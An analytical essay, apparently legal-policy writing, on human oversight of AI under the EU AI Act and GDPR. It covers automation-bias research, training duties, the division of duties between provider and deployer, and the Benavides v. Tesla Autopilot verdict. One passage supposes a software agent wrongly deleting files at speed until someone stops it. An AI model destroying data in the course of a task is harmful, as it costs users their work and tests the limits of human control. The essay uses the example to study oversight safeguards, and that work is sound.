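The regulation's closest equivalent to a safe state is the "target stop area", the place where stopping reduces risk the most under the circumstances. That could be a hard shoulder or, if the car cannot change lanes by itself, it may be the lane the car is already in. A car stopped in a motorway lane is in the same position as the vehicles that the two Fords hit in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The car therefore has to reach only the least risky place available, and its maker has to show the approval body how it does this.

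Article 14 would benefit from a similar reading. A "safe state" could reasonably mean the least harmful condition the system can reach from where it is when someone presses the stop button. It cannot mean a state without risk, because many systems have none. A provider would then have to work out what happens to half-finished work. For example, if software moving patient records between two databases deletes the old copies before writing the new ones, halting it between those steps would lose the records.

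### Sorting AI uses by time budget

Langer and colleagues separate real-time uses such as autonomous vehicles, where an overseer may need to stay vigilant for long periods, from hiring and credit scoring, where ethical judgement may matter more. Uses can be divided further by how much time an overseer has to intervene. The times below are rough estimates based on how such systems generally work. Some of the uses below, including most trading, fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list.

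| Use | Likely time budget | What stopping can achieve | How stopping can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit or benefit decisions | Days, if the decision waits for sign-off | Prevents the wrong decision from taking effect | Delays money that people need |
| Clinical alerts | Minutes | Lets staff check the patient before treating | Removes alerts that other patients need |
| Industrial machinery | A second or less | Prevents a second injury, rarely the first | Can drop a load or leave someone trapped |
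| Automated trading | Well under a second per order | Limits further losses | Can leave half of a paired trade open |
| Software agents | Seconds or less per action | Limits the number of bad actions | Can leave a task half done |

The right to override is most useful for credit and benefit decisions, but the days in the table can overstate the time available for review. A caseworker who must review 40 files in an eight-hour day has an average of at most 12 minutes for each, no matter how far off the legal deadline is. If the program cuts off a payment before a person reviews the decision, the reviewer has no time to prevent the cutoff. An office can create time for oversight by delaying when decisions take effect.

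Clinical alerts fall in between. A nurse who receives a doubtful alert usually has time to check the patient. But if a system that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, raises no alert, there is no output to override. This is a silent failure like the missed truck, and neither point (d) nor point (e) helps unless the nurse notices the illness independently.

With fast systems, the value of a late stop depends largely on whether the harm happens once or accumulates. A late stop cannot prevent a single blow from a robot arm, but it can limit harm that accumulates. The damage done before the stop is roughly the rate of harmful actions multiplied by the overseer's total response time. If a software agent is wrongly deleting 20 files a second and would continue for ten minutes, an overseer who takes 15 seconds to notice and stop it loses 300 files and saves 11,700.

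De Lemos Campos argues in *The illusion of human supervision* that Article 14 assumes people can monitor and intervene at all times, and that the operator of an autonomous vehicle is "set up to fail". The takeover research largely supports this for hazards that leave two or three seconds to respond. But de Lemos Campos reads the law too strictly, taking "effectively overseen" to mean constantly supervised. Paragraph 3 requires measures that suit the system's risks and autonomy, and allows the provider to build them into the system.

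A provider of a fast system could therefore give the overseer more time to step in. An agent could hold irreversible actions, such as deletions and payments, until someone approves them, and carry out the rest immediately. Holding every action would be a mistake, because at 500 actions a day and 15 seconds each, approvals would take over two hours, and the overseer would soon be approving actions without checking them. A trading firm could set a loss limit at which the software stops automatically, and a factory could use a sensor that halts the machine when someone steps too close.

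In the last two cases a machine stops the system, and the person acts earlier, by setting the limit and deciding where to run the system.

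## What training and AI-literacy duties can and cannot fix

Training could improve what overseers know about a system's limits, how well they spot its errors, and how long they keep paying attention, but it won't necessarily improve all three. For example, a course that explains when a program tends to go wrong may not help a caseworker concentrate in the seventh hour of a shift.

### Article 4 before and after July 2026

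Article 4 of the AI Act deals with AI literacy, roughly the skills and understanding a person needs to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Legislators weakened Article 4 in the July 2026 amendments. Article 26(2) sets a separate duty concerning the people who oversee high-risk systems.

| | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers | Deployers |
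| Systems | All AI systems | All AI systems | High-risk systems |
| Whose ability | Staff and others who use AI on their behalf | The same people | People assigned to oversight |
| What the law asks for | Measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of AI literacy | Measures to support the development of AI literacy | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority |

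Under the new Article 4, companies also need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

European Union legislators say in recital 8 of the amending regulation that a strict duty would not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and that it added to the compliance burden, especially for smaller firms. They add that literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal duties and penalties. The first point has some merit, since a shop that drafts emails with a chatbot doesn't need a hospital's training programme. But the original article already required companies to take account of their staff's knowledge and the context of use, and the recital gives no figures for the burden.

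The Commission had proposed going further and leaving it to governments to encourage literacy. The EU's two data-protection bodies objected in a joint opinion in January 2026, arguing that companies should keep the duty and that any government role should be additional. Legislators kept a duty on companies, in the weaker form. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from a German platform that offers free AI courses, welcomed the result as a pragmatic recalibration.

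The amended article is close to a pure presence requirement. A company that buys a two-hour video course and records who watched it has a good claim to have complied, even if nobody checked what the viewers learned. A regulator could still argue that a worthless course does not "support" literacy, but an employee's ignorance would not in itself be a breach. The amendment probably weakens human oversight only modestly, because the old wording concerned how much people knew rather than how many errors they caught, so it was not an effectiveness requirement either.

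### The duty to assign competent overseers

The wording of Article 26(2) is unchanged, but its start has been delayed. According to the law firm Steptoe, the postponement covers all high-risk obligations, so the duty starts on the same dates as Article 14. Until then, the softened Article 4 is the only training rule in the AI Act that a bank using a credit-scoring tool has to meet.

Once it applies, Article 26(2) will be more demanding than Article 4 because the word "necessary" ties an overseer's competence to the job. A deployer whose overseer cannot do that job will not be able to rely on the caveat in Article 4. But Article 26(2) does not specify what the overseer must be able to do. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, point out that current legislation does not define the competencies overseers need. A deployer could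 therefore present a certificate from a general AI course and argue that the course was the necessary training. Whether that argument should succeed depends on what such training achieves.

### What drivers do with what they are told

In an experiment for NHTSA, drivers' training affected how they held the wheel but not how quickly they responded to danger. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, modified an Infiniti so that its steering assistance could work at high or low capability. They gave 96 drivers training that described either a more or a less capable system, and in half of the combinations the description did not match the car.

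The participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where they texted, watched a video or simply drove. In the seventh of 12 trials, either the car began to leave its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

Drivers whose training raised their expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel on public roads, whichever version of the car they had. Training can therefore make supervision worse if it oversells the system. Neither the training nor the car's capability had a detectable effect on response times in the surprise event. Several drivers across the groups did not brake for the slow vehicle and relied on the cruise control to do it. With four groups and two kinds of surprise, each combination had only about 12 drivers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

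A product's name also gives drivers an idea of what to expect. A Tesla owner may read the manual's warnings once but sees or hears the name "Autopilot" for years. NHTSA worried that this name invites too much trust because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Other manufacturers generally used words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply that the driver and the automation work together. NHTSA was judging the wording and did not report an experiment on the name, but the hands-off driving in Russell's study makes the concern more plausible.

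Offices can run into the same conflict. A vendor might promote a tool as more accurate than any caseworker, while the training course tells caseworkers to question it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested annotations, and those with more favourable attitudes towards AI were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes. This does not prove that marketing causes people to miss errors, but a deployer that wants critical reviewers should be wary of promoting the tool to them.

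Knowing a system's limits helps most when a driver can see the limit coming. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations in which an automated driving system would predictably fail. As such a failure approached, the drivers changed where they looked. They also put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when the failure was unpredictable, such as a mechanical fault. Because all 16 drivers were trained, the comparison does not show how much of this behaviour was due to the training.

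Training cannot cover a limit that the maker has not disclosed, such as the speed above which Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles. Even a disclosed limit may be hard to act on if the screen doesn't show which files it affects.

### Drivers who watched the hazard and hit it

Test-track experiments at Volvo Cars provide striking evidence against relying on instruction. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports on 106 drivers who supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to deal with because the automation did not.

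The researchers had explained the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility to supervise. Reminders during the drive kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. With a sample of that size, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%, and even 19% is high.

Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to drivers' expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act, presumably because half an hour of faultless driving had led them to expect that the car would. Waiting too long could not be distinguished from looking away in the Autopilot crash figures, but the experiments show that it does happen and that a perfect attention monitor would not prevent it.

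A test track differs from a road, and some participants may have assumed the experimenters would never let them hit a real car. Instruction may still have helped, since more drivers might have crashed without it, but the result shows that a driver can be informed, reminded and attentive and still fail. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the system needs an active driver who shares control.

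### Attention over time

After the surprise event in Russell's experiment, drivers in all groups were more likely to have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and they looked less at the texts and videos. The training had not produced these changes. However, the researchers followed the drivers for only the five trials left in a session of about four hours. The effect of a single scare might fade over weeks without incident, much as attention did in the month-long Tesla study.

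The drivers changed their behaviour after the surprise, but their stated trust in the system did not fall significantly. A deployer that surveyed its overseers about trust after a training course could miss a real improvement or report one that did not exist.

In their influential review of research on automation, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people become complacent when other tasks compete with monitoring for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. The cause is partly workload, which a course cannot change. In the annotation experiment, people were also less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra effort. Even good training does not remove that effort for a caseworker who can approve a file with one click but must type a justification for every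 override.

### Trials with clinicians, officials and students

A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, far more than most employees are likely to get under Article 4. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 of these doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional access to ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

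Doctors offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

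The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Literacy training may help doctors get more out of good answers even if it doesn't make them better at rejecting bad ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that some recent work suggests doctors gain more from AI support when they have had such training.

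Vicente and Matute compared people with and without a warning in three experiments with 616 participants in total. Participants classified images of tissue samples for an invented disease, with help from an AI that was systematically wrong about some of them. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time did more to stop them following its errors than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors and bias also made people less likely to keep repeating the AI's mistakes once they were working alone.

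In the third experiment, however, people with AI support made more errors than people who worked without it, even when they had read the warning. The task was easy to do unaided, so this result does not show that AI support is harmful in general. Participants also classified only 85 images after reading the warning, whereas the effect of an annual course would have to last much longer. Still, a sentence about the error rate is easy to add, and the framing result is a good reason to put "wrong in one case in five" on the screen instead of "80% accurate".

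Other results are weaker. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from five studies and found that a tutorial on logical reasoning made people better at judging their own performance, but no better at the task when the AI was misleading. In an art task, participants who held up well against bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good. Some were probably rejecting more advice of every kind, which is a shift in response bias rather than a gain in skill. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) tested the effects of telling ordinary users of a skin-cancer AI about its limitations. The effects were inconsistent, and the particular cases users saw mattered more than what the researchers told them.

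Evidence on officials is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* found no automation bias among 1,345 civil servants, meaning that they did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Officials who trusted both too much would also show no bias by this measure. The civil servants also did not follow advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, although members of the public in an earlier round had done so. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have taught these officials more than a course could, and employers cannot reproduce that experience through training.

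A short exercise just before the work may reduce a specific bias. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants in a simulated hiring task made decisions that were 13% less biased when they began with a test designed to reveal unconscious associations, which still leaves most of the bias in place.

Expertise in the underlying job seems to protect people better than general knowledge about AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some in which the AI had falsely flagged an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group had only about three readers, and in the larger mammogram experiment even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.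 Still, this evidence favours a hospital choosing a radiologist with 20 years of practice over a novice with an AI certificate.

### Practice on failures

Defenders of training can fairly object that most of these studies tested briefings and warnings, whereas professions that take automation seriously train people differently. Airline pilots rehearse failures in simulators, and an instructor who knows what went wrong tells them what they missed. They return for regular checks and cannot keep flying passengers if they fail.

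Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* isolated the value of practising on an automated aid's failures. In the experiment, 23 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, students in one group also encountered two faults that the aid failed to report, and were told whether they had caught them.

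In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then stayed silent about the tenth fault. Among students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised. At the next silent failure, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the warned group had learned almost as much from one real failure as the others had from training. Drivers can learn this lesson safely in a simulator, but those who have only read the warnings may first learn it when the system fails to respond to a stopped truck.

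The benefit did not carry over to other kinds of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked up everything they needed to prove it wrong, much like the Volvo drivers who looked straight at the obstacle. Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found the reverse pattern in an earlier experiment. Students who practised on wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

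The participants were small groups of students, tested on the same day they were trained. Even so, the first effect is large enough that it is hard to take literally the statement in Parasuraman and Manzey's review that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The claim, from a review whose co-author Manzey also worked on the research, is more convincing if "prevented" means "eliminated". Practice can greatly reduce a particular kind of error, at least for a while, but overseers need to practise on each way the system fails.

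Feedback matters for the same reason. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who learned after each round whether the AI had been right adjusted their reliance to its accuracy within a few interactions. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in ordinary use, because people tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, and some questions never get a definite answer. In the chess study that Liu reanalysed, performance fell sharply when the AI's quality dropped and then only partly recovered.

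A general literacy course has none of these features. It usually covers AI as a whole instead of the system the employee uses, ends without a test on realistic failures, and gives no feedback once the work begins. Even the pilots' regime has limits. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report.

A benefits office could borrow the useful parts at a reasonable cost. It could take 100 old files whose correct outcomes are known from later checks, make sure that 20 contain errors typical of the program, and mark each caseworker's decisions. In the earlier example, where the program makes 20 mistakes in a month's 400 files, each caseworker would get feedback on a month's worth of errors in a few days. The office would have to count wrongly rejected files as well as missed errors, and tell staff that errors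 are much rarer in real work, or the exercise could make them suspicious of everything.

The exercise might also show that nearly everyone misses the out-of-date income figures because the correct ones are in a separate database. The office would then do better to have the software display both sets of figures side by side than to train staff to open that database for every file and hope that they keep doing so.

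## How the law divides oversight between provider and deployer

The AI Act divides oversight between the provider, which designs the system and explains how people should oversee it, and the deployer, which chooses those people and organises their work. Either can fail at its part, and can often blame the other. The deployer also usually depends on the provider for design changes. For example, an office that wants its software to show two income figures side by side usually has to ask the company that built it.

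### A hiring tool from design to use

Suppose an employer uses a scoring tool to cut 600 job applications to 30 interviews. The tool sometimes counts a year of parental leave as unemployment and lowers the applicant's score. A recruiter could catch this by opening the original CV, but the main screen shows only the score. The table follows the wording of Article 14(3), Article 13 of the GDPR and the European Commission's Article 26.

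| Stage | Duty | How a failure can pass to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Design (provider, Article 14(3)) | Build oversight measures into the tool, identify measures for the employer to carry out, or both | The provider leaves the CV off the main screen and tells the employer to have recruiters open it |
| Instructions (provider, Article 13) | Give concise, complete, correct and clear information | The provider lists so many limitations that it can claim to have warned of any failure |
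| Staffing (employer, Article 26(2)) | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The employer gives a trained recruiter too little time, then blames the tool |
| Use (employer, Article 26(1)) | Take measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions | The provider blames any departure from the instructions, and the employer calls them unworkable |
| Monitoring (employer, Article 26(5)) | Monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions and report risks | The employer replies that the instructions never mentioned the check that would have revealed the problem |

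The provider's design choices affect how well the deployer can oversee the tool. If the provider tells recruiters to open the CV of everyone the tool rejects, and each takes three minutes, 570 rejections need 28.5 hours. An employer that allows two eight-hour days has provided little more than half the time needed. The provider can point to its instruction, and the employer can point to a trained recruiter with the power to override the tool, but no recruiter could have reviewed every CV properly in that time. Showing the employment dates beside the score would probably have prevented more errors than the instruction did. Because Article 9 requires providers to reduce risk through design before relying on information and training, a provider that could easily have changed the screen would have a weak defence.

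The employer has a partial defence in Article 26(3), which preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The employer can choose how to carry out the measures, but the provision is hard to read as permission to make them impossible. Article 26(2) requires "necessary support" for overseers, which the Act doesn't define but which probably includes time to read the file.

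The monitoring duty may discourage employers from testing how well their recruiters catch the tool's errors. If an employer has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. A test showing that recruiters miss most errors may require the employer to take these steps, so an employer that never tests has less to report. A regulator could answer that obvious warning signs count as "reason to consider", whether or not the employer looked into them. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty more easily, by complying with the internal-governance rules in EU financial law.

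The provider also decides first whether an Annex III system is high-risk at all. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority reviews this assessment beforehand and that the criteria overlook automation bias. A tool meant only to support a completed human assessment can be exempt from the high-risk rules even if people defer to it in practice. The hiring tool could not use this exception if it profiles applicants, but other tools could, and then neither the provider's high-risk duties nor the deployer's duties under Article 26 would apply.

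### Paper evidence and private contracts

Many deployers offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A chart shows who has the job, but at most begins to show that the person has the competence and support to do it. Bauer makes a similar point about assignments and training records, which outsiders can observe but are a poor proxy for the ability to override a system.

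Bauer expects that, until the high-risk duties apply, contracts will determine whether human backup is real, if anything does. A company selling AI-assisted work could promise to pay when its human checks fail. If a failure costs the customer €10,000 and the customer has a 50% chance of proving it, the payment must be at least €20,000 to cover the loss on average (€10,000 ÷ 0.5). Proof becomes harder if the checker relies on the same underlying AI model as the original work, because both may make the same mistake.

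A court may refuse to enforce a payment that far exceeds the loss. English courts ask whether the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the customer. Bauer suggests that keeping human skills in reserve could be such an interest but knows of no court that has accepted this. Contracts can therefore move some of the cost of failed oversight, but mainly between companies, and a rejected applicant is not a party to them.

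### Who controls the causes of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act makes the wrong party responsible for automation bias, or at least only one of the right parties. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of the bias. Yet the research they cite links the bias not only to the interface but also to tiredness, workload, task complexity, the social environment and whether people must answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the employer controls workload and much of the rest, and can also train recruiters or test their susceptibility to the bias before assigning them to oversight.

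Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this mismatch to EU product-safety law, which focuses on whoever supplies the product. They propose reading Articles 14 and 26 together, so that a deployer must also enable awareness of automation bias to the extent that it controls the causes. This is a sensible reading, but a deployer facing a fine would reply that legislators named automation bias in Article 14 and left it out of Article 26. In their published abstract, Laux and Ruschemeier call for technical standards that hold both providers and deployers accountable, which would be a safer basis than a court's interpretation.

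The deployer also largely controls incentives. An employer that rewards recruiters for the number of applications they process gives them a reason to accept the score. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) observes that companies usually give the oversight job to someone already on staff. She also cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading, which she links to the volume of work. This anecdote concerns model training rather than a deployer's overseers, but a better interface would not have fixed the contractors' incentives.

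Still, there is a good case for the Act's split. Only the provider can normally change the interface, and only the employer can decide that a recruiter will review 50 applications a day instead of 300. A provider with 500 customers cannot supervise each one's staffing, so if it were responsible for their workloads, it would need to inspect their offices or charge all of them for the carelessness of a few. Making employers responsible for the screen design would leave them liable for something they could only complain about.

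Automation bias often comes from the combination of the provider's design and the deployer's workload. A screen that works for 50 applications a day may fail at 300, and the provider and deployer can then each say that their own part was adequate. Laux and Ruschemeier find it unclear how to separate a provider's breach of Article 14(4)(b) from a deployer's breach of Article 26(2). The provider could test reviewers at several workloads and state a maximum in the instructions. The deployer would then have to staff the work accordingly or depart from the instructions openly. Article 13 does not expressly require such a maximum, but the complete and relevant information it does require could include one.

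### Autopilot as a test of the split

Tesla told Autopilot drivers to supervise the car, much as an AI provider might rely on its instructions, and NHTSA later found the company's controls insufficient. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), a Level 2 system should be designed to help the driver monitor it, so telling drivers to pay attention was only part of the maker's job.

NHTSA was applying US vehicle-safety law, so its conclusion does not bind anyone interpreting Article 14(3), but its reasoning applies well there too. A provider that assigns a safeguard to people should ask whether they will carry it out, particularly when the provider can foresee that many will not.

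The analogy with driver assistance is weaker for deployers. Tesla supplied its system to private drivers with no employer in between, and those drivers would not count as deployers under the AI Act. A company that buys a hiring tool can test it, adjust workloads and replace recruiters who accept its scores without checking them. A court could reasonably expect more from that company than NHTSA expected from motorists, which strengthens the case for giving deployers their own duties.

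### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury had to divide responsibility between a careless driver and the maker of the system he was supposed to supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

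McGee had considerable control over what happened. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that he was using Autopilot on a road that Tesla's instructions excluded and had pressed the accelerator to exceed a 45-mile-an-hour limit. Autopilot had also locked him out for inattention 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. He could end a lockout by shifting into park and back into drive. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

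The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers more effectively, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone caused the crash. He had not read the warnings, his foot was on the accelerator, and he admitted that he would not have crashed had he paid attention. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs wanted, and that Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made.

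That defence is more persuasive on braking for an obstacle off the road than on the other two points. Since 2017, General Motors had sold Super Cruise, which used a camera to monitor the driver and worked only on mapped highways. A longer lockout would also have required no new technology, although it might not have changed McGee's behaviour.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

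The total is in dispute because a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla counted only its own $43 million share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs counted all $129 million, which would leave the award unchanged.

Tesla has not yet persuaded a court to overturn the verdict. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla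 in July. A Florida bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance makers died in committee in March, but its sponsor can file it again.

On appeal, business groups argue that the verdict will discourage safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) contends that adding one useful feature, which a reckless driver then misused, should not make a manufacturer liable for omitting others. It also warns that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. The trade-off is real, and making companies pay for every misuse would be a bad rule, but the plaintiffs' monitoring theory was narrower. McGee's car had recorded his inattention 23 times and kept letting him switch Autopilot back on.

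Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) focuses on the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Tesla relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 Florida appeal ruling that rejected punitive damages over the Delray Beach crash. The Eleventh Circuit could therefore remove the punitive damages without overturning the finding that Tesla was partly responsible.

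The case also shows why control of records matters when two parties blame each other. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for deliberate violations, Electrek reports. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. A rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until after that period, and the employer may depend on the provider for the rest of the evidence.

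### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas in Elish's account the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

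*Benavides* fits this description only in part. The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, but he did control his speed, his route and his phone. Tesla also must pay a large sum if the verdict survives, so blaming the driver did not fully protect the company.

Drivers who are hurt or killed have weaker claims than bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes killed the driver, and that under most states' rules a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. A finding that Tesla was 33% responsible could therefore cost it $243 million if a bystander sues but nothing if the driver's family does.

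Criminal cases fit Elish's description better. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. The NTSB blamed Vasquez's distraction but also faulted Uber's safety procedures, its supervision of operators and its failure to guard against complacency. Uber had decided to put one operator in each car instead of two. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company criminally. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

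Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when it ran a red light in Gardena, California, in December 2019 and killed two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and, like Vasquez, received probation. Both could have watched the road, but each prosecution dealt with a few seconds of one person's conduct, while the companies' choices about design and supervision had affected many drives. Criminal law is poorly suited to dividing fault between operator and company, because a prosecutor has to prove a case against a particular defendant, and an operator's distraction is much easier to prove than a company's poor planning.

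A recruiter who misses an error does not personally breach Article 26, because the AI Act places its oversight duties on the employer. The employer can still discipline the recruiter whose name is in the log. Whether that is fair depends on what the recruiter could have done with the time and information available. Someone who ignored a clear warning deserves some blame, but someone who had 96 seconds per application and no CV on the screen probably does not.

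### What EU liability law adds

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to claim from manufacturers, and it covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. As Bauer explains, it provides for disclosure of evidence and for presumptions of defect and causation, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer has the burden of rebutting these presumptions.

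A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, an injured person could argue that a system is defective because nobody could effectively oversee it. A patient harmed by an AI medical device might make this argument against the provider. A claim over the hospital's staffing failures would fall outside the directive, which covers manufacturers and certain others in the supply chain but not deployers as such.

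The directive also treats shared fault differently than the *Benavides* verdict did. A manufacturer's liability to the victim does not fall when a third party, such as a careless driver, contributed to the damage. In a similar European case, a bystander who proved a defect could recover full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then seek a contribution from the driver under national law. If the careless driver was the injured person, a court could reduce or refuse compensation.

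The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover a lost job opportunity or discrimination in itself, so it does not help the applicant whose parental leave the hiring tool misread.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have been more useful here because it would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including claims against deployers that had failed to use or monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would make easier. Bauer records that the Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and has not proposed a successor. The applicant must now rely on national fault rules or on discrimination law. EU discrimination law can shift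 the burden of proof to the employer, but only after the applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, and most of those facts are in the provider's and employer's records.

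## How the GDPR treats a decision that a human has reviewed

The rejected job applicant may also have a claim under data-protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR is already in force and, unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, gives rights directly to the person a decision affects. But those rights depend on how far a human took part in the decision, so an organisation can try to avoid them by adding a reviewer who contributes almost nothing.

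### Article 22 step by step

An applicant who relies on Article 22 has to work through four questions.

1. Does the decision have legal or similarly significant effects? Ending a benefit has a legal effect. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives two further examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.
2. Is the decision "based solely on automated processing" of personal data? This includes profiling.
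3. Does an exception apply? An organisation may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented.
4. What safeguards follow? Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must lay down suitable safeguards itself.

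Laux and Ruschemeier explain the exceptions as cases where a voluntary contract, a legislator's decision or the person's own consent protects the person's interests instead. That reasoning is weak for job applicants, who can rarely refuse an employer's terms without giving up the chance of a job.

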